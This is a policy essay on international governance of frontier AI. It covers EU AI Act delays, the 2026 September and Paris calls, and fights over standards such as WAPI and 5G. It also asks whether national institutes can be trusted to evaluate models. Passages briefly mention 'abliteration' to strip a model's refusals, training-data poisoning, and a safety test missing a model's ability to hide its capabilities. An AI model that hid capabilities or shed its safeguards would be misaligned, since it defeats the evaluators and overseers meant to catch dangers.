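Moving abroad does not exempt a developer from the Act, because its duties depend on where it sells the model, not where it has its offices. But the Act constrains a model much less if the developer keeps it for internal use.

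The last condition holds for only some duties. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer will almost always train one for the whole world. If European law leads it to test whether that model can help someone make biological weapons, or to guard it better against theft, everyone benefits. Release dates, filters and individual features are much easier to vary by country. Anthropic had to switch off its models for Americans too in the June shutdown, but that was because the American order concerned users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check and which is far harder to determine than the country a user is in.

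The Brussels effect should therefore be fairly strong for testing and security, and weak for rules on how people use AI. But this is hard to confirm from developers' behaviour. Several had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish them, so Europe's rules cannot fully explain their current practice.

Legislators outside Europe have only partly followed its example. A South Korean law has imposed special duties for "high-impact" AI since January 2026. Colorado adopted what Faveri and colleagues call the first comprehensive AI law for the private sector in an American state. It requires developers and users of AI to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination, but a task force soon began working on changes. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued. In all three places, legislators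 focused mainly on the harmful use of AI in ordinary decisions and less on the dangers of frontier models.

### The cost of postponing the high-risk rules

The EU's main requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect days earlier, on 27 July, and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

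The Commission had a good practical reason for a delay. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, so companies would have had to meet the duties without the standards meant to explain them. A small company could have faced heavy legal costs just to find out what "suitable data" meant. But industry had also lobbied hard for a delay, and the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive.

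The delay hurt Europe's claim to lead. Governments considering copying the Act could see that the EU itself had been unable to apply it on time. Companies elsewhere could hope to avoid complying by lobbying for long enough. The EU's political will, one of Bradford's conditions, therefore looks weaker, at least for everyday uses of AI.

The damage is smaller for frontier models, because the amendment did not postpone their safety duties. OpenAI, for example, still has to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks. The delay affects people such as a job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm, who must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. European leaders have also become more ambitious about frontier risks. On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier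 AI models*, 2026).

### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for international oversight of frontier AI on 21 September 2026, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish list at the launch has leaders from 20 countries. One more country had joined when the Dutch government published the same text, which news reports on 22 September described as a statement by 21 countries and the European Commission.

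The first signatories include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and Kazakhstan also signed, although both had joined China's plan for WAICO two months earlier.

The call makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators.
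2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

This goes beyond what the American developers offered in their September plan, and the demand for verification goes beyond WAICO's functions. But the wording is cautious. The call asks companies to develop protocols with mandatory tests, but does not commit any of the governments to pass a law requiring the tests. It asks UN members only to "explore" a new institution, and it proposes no thresholds.

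The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026) notes that the absence of the two superpowers raised doubts about the prospects for global rules. The absence of France and the UK also hurt, because France is home to Mistral and the UK has the best-funded national AI institute.

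### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society groups, and says the list is still open. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, bringing the total to nine countries. It no longer listed Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which left nine companies.

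*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Most of the countries behind the September call, including Germany and Australia, did not sign either. Only five countries appear on both coalitions' published lists.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. This may be the most useful promise in the text for a country without its own testing institute, because its officials could compare models without testing them.

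Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This includes models that never reach the market, an area where the EU's law is weak. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and agree that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even across borders.

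Much of this is qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but the text does not specify which country's authorities count for a company that sells worldwide. OpenAI could read this as a promise to follow American standards, and France as a promise to follow European ones. The published copies also differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits it.

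CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. The criticism is fair because the declaration has no deadlines, no shared limits on risk and no penalties. But some frontier developers signed it, so journalists, customers and employees can hold them to specific promises, which is an advantage over the September call.

### Britain as broker, India as holdout

The UK wants to bring the superpowers into an agreement instead of working around them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that Britain would act as an honest broker and seek a global AI deal during its 2027 G20 presidency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The G20 is a sensible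 place to try because the United States, China, India and the EU are all members.

The British government calls its planned agreement the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. On 30 November, Burnham asked countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. Few governments would reject that principle. They are more likely to disagree over who checks that a developer has kept control, and what happens if the developer has not.

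Britain's ties to Washington may help it as a broker, but they also make it less independent. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham used the same UN speech to argue for global rules and to announce that the UK was building an AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president rejects such rules. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to the plan.

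The UK has also decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Because the G20 works by consensus, one member that delayed the compact might also delay British legislation.

Britain has made smaller agreements. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), signed in October, the two countries will share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 12 November. It covers testing, evaluation, computing power and defence, and states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Such agreements don't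 need consent from the United States or China, and they let officials who test models learn from each other.

India signed neither the September call nor, on the lists published so far, the Paris Call. Its government chose "impact" rather than "safety" as the theme of the summit it hosted in February 2026. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and it subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups. India has many engineers and users but no frontier developer, so it has reason to fear that strict rules would make it harder for its companies to catch up. A coalition of middle powers would be much stronger with India in it. OpenAI has described India as its second-largest market, and any American developer would find it hard to ignore a condition India set for entering that market.

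### The United Nations route

The UN is the only one of these forums in which every country can take part. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. Governments with few experts of their own can use the panel's work to understand the risks without relying on an account from a superpower or a company. Governments can discuss such evidence at the annual Dialogue, which next meets in New York in 2027.

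Neither body can order a developer to do anything. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to go further and develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The deadline is ambitious, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how much effort to put into the plan.

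The middle powers and China both want a larger role for the UN, but for partly different reasons. China stresses equal rights for states and access to technology. The September call also supports wider access, but proposes independent evaluation and an institution that could help verify what developers do. The Chinese government might support the UN in principle but still object to foreign evaluators in its country's laboratories, and the American government might object too. The General Assembly cannot overrule either government, since its resolutions on such matters are not binding, and both countries can veto Security Council resolutions.

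### Are international bodies splitting into blocs?

The middle powers would have little room for rules of their own if international organisations were dividing into an American camp and a Chinese one. A project at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge looked for such a split in 1,041 policy documents written over a decade by nine international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) summarises the results.

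The researchers expected fragmentation but found similar priorities nearly everywhere, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers, and cooperation on security. The bodies differed in their methods. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum relies on human officials to approve the use of AI in decisions. ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on shared principles that each member applies in its own way.

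Turbov calls these approaches "functionally equivalent", because each is supposed to let people examine, contest and correct a decision. On this view, countries can work together without identical rules, as long as their rules give the same protection. Turbov also argues that countries gain influence by hosting other countries' negotiations, which is encouraging for middle powers. ASEAN, for instance, deals with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its governance initiative and with Delhi on practical skills, without committing itself to any of them.

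The study is good evidence against the idea that every AI policy has become a contest between two blocs, but weaker evidence about frontier safety. Most international bodies publish only what their members can agree on, so disagreement tends not to appear in their documents. Several of the bodies also share members, and China leads none of those Turbov names. Their similar priorities are therefore less surprising than they may seem.

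The shared priorities are also broad, and Turbov does not list tests for dangerous capabilities or limits on the release of models among them. Two governments can both support "accountability" and still disagree about whether a foreign evaluator may examine an unreleased model. The four approaches to transparency are not clearly equivalent either. For example, telling a loan applicant that an algorithm rejected her does not give her a way to appeal.

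### Can countries without frontier developers enforce anything?

Sceptics argue that the middle powers have little ability to enforce the rules they write. However good those rules are, if the developers are in California and Hangzhou, only the American and Chinese governments can inspect their laboratories or stop a training run. A group of countries that banned a developer's models as punishment might hurt its own hospitals and businesses more than the developer.

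Supporters of such rules usually argue that the middle powers have leverage because developers need customers. The EU, the UK, Japan and Canada together have about 680 million people, roughly twice the population of the United States. If all of them required the same independent test before a model went on sale, few companies could afford to lose those sales, and a country that banned an untested model would no longer be at a disadvantage against the others. But they have not agreed on such a test, and the United States could retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

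Some middle powers also control parts of the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply many of the specialized chemicals used in chipmaking, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. In theory, these countries could require buyers to accept safety inspections.

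In practice this power would be hard to use. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against ASML as well as the Netherlands. ASML sells the machines to chipmakers, mostly in Asia, rather than to AI developers, so a ban would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first and take years to affect an AI laboratory in California. So far the Netherlands has used this power mainly to restrict sales to China, largely at the urging of the United States.

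Market access is therefore the better tool, and governments could begin with their own purchases. The countries that signed the Paris Call have already promised to publish evaluation results in a standard format. They could agree to buy frontier models for their ministries and health services only from developers that provide results in this format from an independent evaluator. This would need no treaty and, in most of these countries, probably no new law. It would give companies a commercial reason to accept outside testing of the models they sell, though it would not cover models they keep for their own use.

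## What a country loses when another country sets the standard

The middle powers worry about depending on either superpower. Many in Washington have a narrower worry, that China will write the rules for AI if the United States stays out of international rule-making. They call this ceding ground. Wong and Fedasiuk set out the warning in detail in May 2026. They expect the laboratories, safety assessments and datasets that China is promoting to help determine which AI services much of the world uses in ten years, so they want the United States to join the international work and argue for its interests there.

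They warn that American companies would pay more to comply with foreign rules, Chinese companies would find it easier to export, Chinese political values would get into the tests, and China would gain diplomatic credit. A country could suffer one of these losses without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Costs, exports, values and credit

Suppose Indonesia adopted rules like China's on training data and the registration of models. An American developer could build a special version for Indonesia, stay out of the market, or comply and take the blame for suppressing its users' questions. Wong and Fedasiuk consider all three options unattractive and point to Google's experience in China. Google launched a censored search engine there in 2006, withdrew in 2010, and failed to return in 2018 after its employees revolted against the plan. A chatbot would be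 harder to censor than a search engine because its answers are less predictable than a list of links. Wong and Fedasiuk also mention Apple, which has delayed several AI features in the EU and blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

Both examples involve binding laws in very large markets. A voluntary international standard costs a company nothing until a government or an important customer requires it. Part of the cost comes from differences between countries' rules, whoever writes them. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) cites an estimate that divergent standards were costing the United States $20–40 billion in lost sales by 1998. Carmakers, for example, had to crash-test their cars twice because American and European regulators used different dummies. An American company might therefore save money if every country adopted the same Chinese standard, as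 long as the company could meet it. The problem becomes serious when the standard requires something the company is unwilling to do, such as censoring its model.

The export argument is that Chinese models already comply with Chinese rules, so if those rules spread along with Chinese computing equipment and developer tools, programmers in the countries that adopt them will probably start from a Chinese model and get used to the applications built on it. Besides the joint standards with Laos and Cambodia, Wong and Fedasiuk cite efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for reference in Southeast Asia.

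Standards can favour a country's own producers. Büthe and Mattli describe a Japanese safety seal for skis, introduced in 1986 at the request of Japan's young ski industry. No foreign manufacturer's skis met the design requirements, and the official reason for the requirements was that Japanese snow was different. But in AI, sales may mostly influence standards, rather than the reverse. A ministry that has already bought a Huawei data centre may adopt Chinese standards because they suit the equipment. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that sales and standards reinforce each other. If sales come first, the United States would gain more from offering cheaper equipment than from sending more people to committee meetings.

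There is good evidence that safety standards within China carry political values. One safety benchmark there has a category for "sensitive politics". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, argue that China is exporting this model of governance and that democracies must act to protect free speech. China is unlikely to export it through an ISO committee, because two-thirds of the participating countries would have to approve something like a test question about Taiwan. A bilateral agreement with a government that already wants to censor its citizens is more plausible, and in that case those citizens, rather than Americans, would lose the most.

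The loss of diplomatic credit is the hardest to measure. Two of WAICO's 38 founding members, Kenya and Kazakhstan, also signed the September call, so any goodwill China has gained has not secured their exclusive support.

None of these losses depends on whether the tests work. Three concern trade and prestige, and the fourth concerns censorship. A country could avoid all four and still use a test that fails to detect that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

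### Why countries fight over a standard that would help them all

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, explained in a 1991 article why countries can agree that they need a common rule and still fight over it. He studied global communications, including broadcasting, satellites and the radio spectrum. He found that the countries disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes where no country can do better without another doing worse. His explanation differs from that of economists who treat failed cooperation as a missed opportunity that better information or institutions could fix, as they often do.

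Electrical plugs illustrate the problem. Every country would gain from a single plug design, since manufacturers could sell the same appliance everywhere. But the countries that changed would have to replace the sockets in millions of homes, so each country would prefer the others to change.

Krasner argued that power decides disputes over standards. When power was lopsided and countries disagreed on basic principles, as with radio broadcasting across borders, they created no common rules. When no country could get what it wanted alone, as with the allocation of radio frequencies, they created rules and changed them as the balance of power shifted. His theory suggests that the United States would largely get its way on testing frontier models, because it has legal power over most of the developers.

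Büthe and Mattli found differences between American and European companies that power could not explain. The United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so their companies should have benefited about equally from international standards. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK that made products such as chemicals, steel and medical devices, and received 1,385 responses. Among the European companies, 93 per cent thought that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of the American ones. American companies also found more often that the first draft of a new ISO or IEC standard differed from what they were already doing.

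Büthe and Mattli's explanation is that European countries were better organised for international standards work. Each usually has a single national standards body with a structure like ISO's, which hears about new projects early, tells the companies they will affect, and settles on one national position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which treat news of international projects as a benefit for paying members. American companies therefore tended to arrive late and disagree with each other. Arriving late is a disadvantage because ISO's procedures do not let a committee reopen settled questions unless a later vote rejects the whole draft.

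*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), which summarises a book on the subject, offers a comparison from financial reporting, where the United States was the well-organised side and American interests tended to win.

This theory gives some support to the warning about ceding ground. China's standards work is centralised, while the American effort on frontier AI is divided among a weak government centre, several companies and an industry body that has not opened yet. But the survey predates China's rise in standards work, and frontier models are very different from products like steel pipes. ISO committees can also overrule objections that lack a technical reason. This helps countries whose experts know how to test frontier models, and most of those experts work for American companies.

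### A game with two tests

Suppose countries A and B each have their own test for dangerous models and must choose which one to use. If they choose the same test, developers need to take only one and the two governments can compare results. The country that wrote the shared test gains a little more than the country that adopts it, because the writer's companies already know how to use it.

The numbers below stand for each country's total benefit.

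| Outcome | If both tests are sound | If B's test misses a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's test | A gets 4, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 3 |
| Both use B's test | A gets 3, B gets 4 | A gets 0.5, B gets 1.5 |
| They use different tests | 1 each | 1 each |

When both tests are sound, a country that follows the other loses 1, because its benefit is 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both used its own test. If it refuses to follow, it loses another 2, because its benefit falls to 1. So if A has firmly committed to its own test, B does best by using it too, and the same is true the other way round. The game therefore has two equilibria in which the countries make a definite choice: both use A's test, or both use B's. In an equilibrium, neither country can gain by switching alone. The countries prefer different equilibria, which is a simple version of Krasner's problem.

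A country can do worse by competing to set the standard than by following. Suppose neither country knows what the other will do, and each chooses its own test with a probability of 60 per cent, the one probability at which the other country does equally well with either test. They choose the same test only 48 per cent of the time, and each gets an average benefit of 2.2, compared with 3 for a country that adopts the other's test once the other has committed to it.

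Now suppose B's test misses a danger, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do. If both countries rely on this test, each loses 2.5 from the mistake, leaving A with 0.5 and B with 1.5. A would get 1 by using its own test instead, so the countries can no longer settle on B's. The only equilibrium left is for both to use A's test. B also prefers this, since it gets 3 by following and would have gotten only 1.5 by leading.

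The quality of a safety test can matter more than who wrote it. Writing the test was worth 1 to B, and B lost 2.5 from the missed danger.

Smaller mistakes can do more lasting damage. B is better off with A's test if the harm from the missed danger is more than 1, but A will abandon B's test by itself only if the harm is more than 2. If the harm is 1.5, both countries would gain by moving to A's test, but neither would gain by moving first, so they could stay with a test that both know is worse. This is a better reason to worry about early standards than national prestige, and it applies just as much to a flawed American test.

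The example fails if the countries disagree about the danger. B may suspect that A invented the flaw to get A's test adopted, and it would have some reason to, since Japan's ski industry also cited safety. B would then still expect to get 4 from its own test, and if it also thought A would eventually give in, it might hold out until they split. The countries need evidence that both accept, and a government that owns one of the competing tests is badly placed to supply it.

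The game also assumes that A's test protects both countries even when B uses a different one. This is reasonable if a developer has to pass both tests before releasing a model anywhere, but wrong if a model that fails in A is sold in B and a criminal there uses it to attack hospitals in A. Still, having different standards may do less harm in AI safety than it does with plugs, because a developer can put a model through both tests, and the second may find something the first missed.

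### WAPI: a large market was not enough

China tried to impose its own standard for wireless networks in 2003. Attackers could easily break Wi-Fi's original encryption. The Chinese government organised research institutes and companies, including Huawei and Lenovo, to develop an alternative called WAPI.

According to Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, the Chinese government announced in November 2003 that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China unless it complied with the WAPI standard. The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and shared it with only 11 Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to go through one of these companies, many of which were their competitors.

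The foreign companies refused. Intel said in April 2004 that it had no plans to sell chips for WAPI, and three senior American officials, including the secretary of state, had already complained to Beijing. Later that month China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, and the United States promised to relax limits on some high-technology exports. China also had little to sell in place of Wi-Fi. Only one Chinese company, Founder, had a certified WAPI product, and its network equipment was incompatible with existing Wi-Fi and too expensive to produce.

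China then asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard. The competing proposal was 802.11i, a more secure version of Wi-Fi developed by the engineering association IEEE. In March 2006, 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI, while 24 of 31 voted for 802.11i. More than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i. Some members also objected that China had developed WAPI in private and kept the algorithm secret, so they could not be sure it had no back door.

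China complained, with some justification, that the process was unfair. The United States had denied visas to three of China's five representatives before an important meeting in Florida in 2004. American power helped decide the result, as Krasner's theory would predict. But WAPI also had the weaknesses that Büthe and Mattli describe, since China had written it without most of the countries and companies whose support it later needed. Even so, InformationWeek reported that New Zealand's standards body thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions to future standards.

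WAPI suggests that a huge market does not by itself let a government impose its standard on everyone else. It also bears on American plans for AI. Hassabis has a good reason to keep his standards body's tests secret, but a foreign government asked to rely on them would be in much the same position as the ISO members who voted on WAPI in 2006 without being able to examine its algorithm.

### 5G: who gained from a shared standard

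The history of mobile phones better supports the warning. InformationWeek notes that Europe's GSM standard, developed in the 1980s, helped make Ericsson and Nokia globally important. American officials later feared that 5G would do the same for Huawei.

Unlike WAPI, 5G is a joint standard that companies from many countries wrote in a body called 3GPP. Chinese companies took part from the start. A company that puts its technology into the standard can own "standard-essential" patents, which others need a licence to use. VentureBeat's *China dusts the U.S., Finland, and South Korea* (2019) reported that China had 34 per cent of the key 5G patent filings. Huawei alone had over 15 per cent, and Qualcomm, the leading American company, had just over 8 per cent.

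IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* values the patent licensing market at $15 billion. South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s patents on 5G means US will pay despite Trump’s ban* explains that Huawei can collect royalties even in countries that ban its equipment. Huawei told an American court that it had earned more than $1.4 billion from licensing.

But patent counts exaggerated Huawei's lead. Companies declare which of their own patents are essential, and many of those patents turn out not to be. Managing IP's *5G SEP leadership in 2021* reports a corrected estimate that Huawei held 9.3 per cent of the truly essential patent families, or possibly less. An analysis described by MLex (2026) weighted patents by how often later patents cited them and how many countries they covered, and ranked Huawei second to Qualcomm. Huawei still had the largest portfolio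 and was among the most active contributors to the standard.

The number of proposals is an even less reliable guide. JETRO (2024), Japan's trade promotion agency, summarises figures from a Chinese government institute. By March 2024, companies had submitted more than 400,000 proposals for 5G, with Huawei submitting the most. 3GPP approved 36.5 per cent of them overall, but the rate ranged from 27 per cent in the radio networks group to 72 per cent in the core networks and terminals group. A company could therefore raise its success rate by working in a different group. An anonymous industry source told Light Reading that 3GPP's members had an unwritten understanding that no company should dominate a standard, so Huawei would end up with 8 to 10 per cent of 5G however much it contributed.

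American companies pay Huawei some royalties for 5G technology, but Qualcomm collects royalties too, and American phones work on 5G networks abroad. Washington's main security concern was Huawei's equipment, which it could ban without giving up the 5G standard.

The financial gain that made 5G standards worth fighting over is mostly missing in AI safety. Nobody pays a royalty when a laboratory checks whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and a government can adopt another country's test without buying that country's models. A country that writes a safety test can still gain if the test suits its own companies, or if its auditors get the work of certifying everyone else.

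### What the 78 Chinese-led standards cover

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country was leading the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular industries. The foundational ones cover areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction, and security and trustworthiness. The others cover uses such as smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water management.

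The Chinese wording in Liu's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) refers to leading or promoting the drafting of standards, so the total includes unfinished standards as well as published ones. Sun Wei, the official who presented the figures, gave examples of both. A standard on AI models for running cities, led by China with experts from 16 countries, had only just become an official project. The first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to judge when industrial machines need repair, had already been published.

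Very few of the 78 projects appear to concern frontier safety. The closest one the regulator described is a guide to the risks of generative AI. The regulator calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing that technology, and specifically mentioned the risks of deepfakes and "poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model through its training data.

ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026) lists the project as a committee draft of a technical specification, a stage it reached in May. The guide will identify sources of risk, the people and organisations that face them, and ways to reduce those risks over a system's life. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *New Work Item Proposal* argues that the guide is needed because existing standards do not define who is responsible for which risk, and because attackers can now manipulate a system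 through its prompts. These are sensible subjects, but the guide belongs with the standards for how organisations manage risk. It would not explain how to test whether a model can take over a company's network, and it sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

None of the regulator's other examples comes closer. The 29 foundational standards may include a few more that are relevant, since "security and trustworthiness" is a broad heading. China's other new projects also lean towards industry. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, experts began drafting global guidelines for factory robots, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). Singapore, not China, proposed the ISO/IEC standard for testing generative AI, a project that TechNode Global also describes as the first of its kind.

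The market regulator's figure of 78 is also a poor measure of influence. In July 2025 the group that handles foundational and international work in China's national AI standards committee counted six published international standards and two proposals, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025). China's work has probably grown since then, but much of the difference must come from what each total includes. The regulator also counted drafts and the projects of 15 other technical bodies.

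Chinese officials also have targets to meet. Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024) describes guidelines under which China was to take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. A numerical target gives officials good reason to start many small projects or divide a large one into parts. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that some of China's activity in standards bodies may be an attempt to maximise volume.

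China does take part. Sun said nearly 400 Chinese experts were registered in ISO and IEC's work on AI. They held 155 registrations in SC 42, the main committee, and covered all of its working groups. If Büthe and Mattli are right that companies win by getting involved early and staying involved, this presence matters more than the 78 projects. Chinese experts will hear about a new proposal on testing frontier models as soon as anyone else does, and they will be there when the group settles its scope.

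A better measure would track how much of a proposal's first draft survives, whether governments cite the resulting standard in their laws, and whether customers ask for it. By this measure, one successful standard on testing could influence frontier safety more than all 49 of China's industrial standards. Those 49 matter more for the commercial side of the warning, since an American company that sells maintenance software to factories has good reason to want its own engineers to help write such standards.

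### Do Chinese models bring Chinese standards with them?

A country can also end up with foreign standards just by using foreign technology. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which are free to download. Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* argues that cheap Chinese AI will become embedded in emerging markets in ways that are hard to reverse. Geopolitical Monitor similarly expects Beijing to use China's standards to lock in Chinese technology early.

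Some Chinese rules are built into the model. A hospital in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model gets one trained not to discuss Tiananmen Square. But most of a safety standard, including test methods, limits on acceptable risk and the duty to report accidents, is not in the weights. The hospital does not have to register its chatbot in Beijing or audit its own data by Chinese rules. It can test the model by British or Singaporean methods, and more thoroughly than it could test a closed American model, because it has the whole model on its own computers. The International Network also used open models in its joint tests of cyber skills.

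Changing models is also easier than replacing a telephone network. Huawei's equipment sits on thousands of masts, and a country that wants to remove it has to send engineers up each one. Developers can often switch a program from one language model to another with a few days' work. Switching is harder if a company has retrained the model on its own data, built its software around how the model behaves, or bought chips that run it especially well. A full package of Chinese chips, data centres and models would therefore lock a country in much more than downloading a model would, as would the American export packages.

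Singapore shows that a country can use Chinese models and still write its own rules. In 2025 its national AI programme built a version of its language model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's Qwen. A few months later the government put forward its own testing standard at ISO. But Singapore has the engineers and money to examine the models it uses. Laos has far less of both, so it is more likely to accept a model together with the standard its supplier recommends.

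For safety, adopting no standard is a greater risk than adopting another country's. A ministry that downloads a model and uses it without testing accepts whatever level of risk the developer thought acceptable, and anyone else in the country can download the same model and remove its safeguards. The ministry needs a test it can afford to run and people who can understand the results, and American membership of more committees would not provide either.

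## Whether one country's evaluators can be trusted to test everyone's models

A ministry that cannot test models itself has to rely on someone else's results. To be trusted, an evaluator must be competent enough to find dangers, such as a model's ability to hack into a bank, and impartial enough to report the same result whoever built the model. The argument for testing by the developers' home country is mostly about competence, but a competent evaluator can still go easy on its own country's companies.

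### What the home country adds to a test

The most useful advantage is probably access to models without their outer safeguards. Commercial models usually run behind filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. CAISI used versions of three American models without these filters for the ability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), though the models could still refuse. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points, GPT-5.5 41 per cent, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 21 per cent. Anyone could have tested GLM-5.2 as well as CAISI did, but an evaluator with an ordinary customer account might have underestimated the American models.

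Early access gives an evaluator time to test a model thoroughly before anyone can misuse it. UK AISI and CAISI lacked good access in July 2026, when they jointly tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results a week after the model's release, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* explains that the model's hosting arrangements limited them to selected cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

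Classified knowledge should help evaluators most in tests for biological and nuclear weapons risks, where they have to tell a useful answer from a confident mistake. CAISI's published biology results measure whether a model complies with a sensitive request and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that described an unworkable virus at length would therefore look dangerous. CAISI may check accuracy in classified tests.

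Computing power matters for long tests, such as simulated attacks that use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, but many useful tests are cheap. Japan's AI Safety Institute estimated that running all 41 ExploitBench tasks on GLM-5.3 cost $679, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A middle power can afford a good deal of testing if it can get access to the model.

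### The American and British institutes compared

CAISI, the American institute, has about an eighth of the budget of UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff. UK AISI also got access to Mythos Preview, so a foreign institute can test an unreleased American model if the developer agrees. The June export controls showed that this access is less secure than an American agency's could be.

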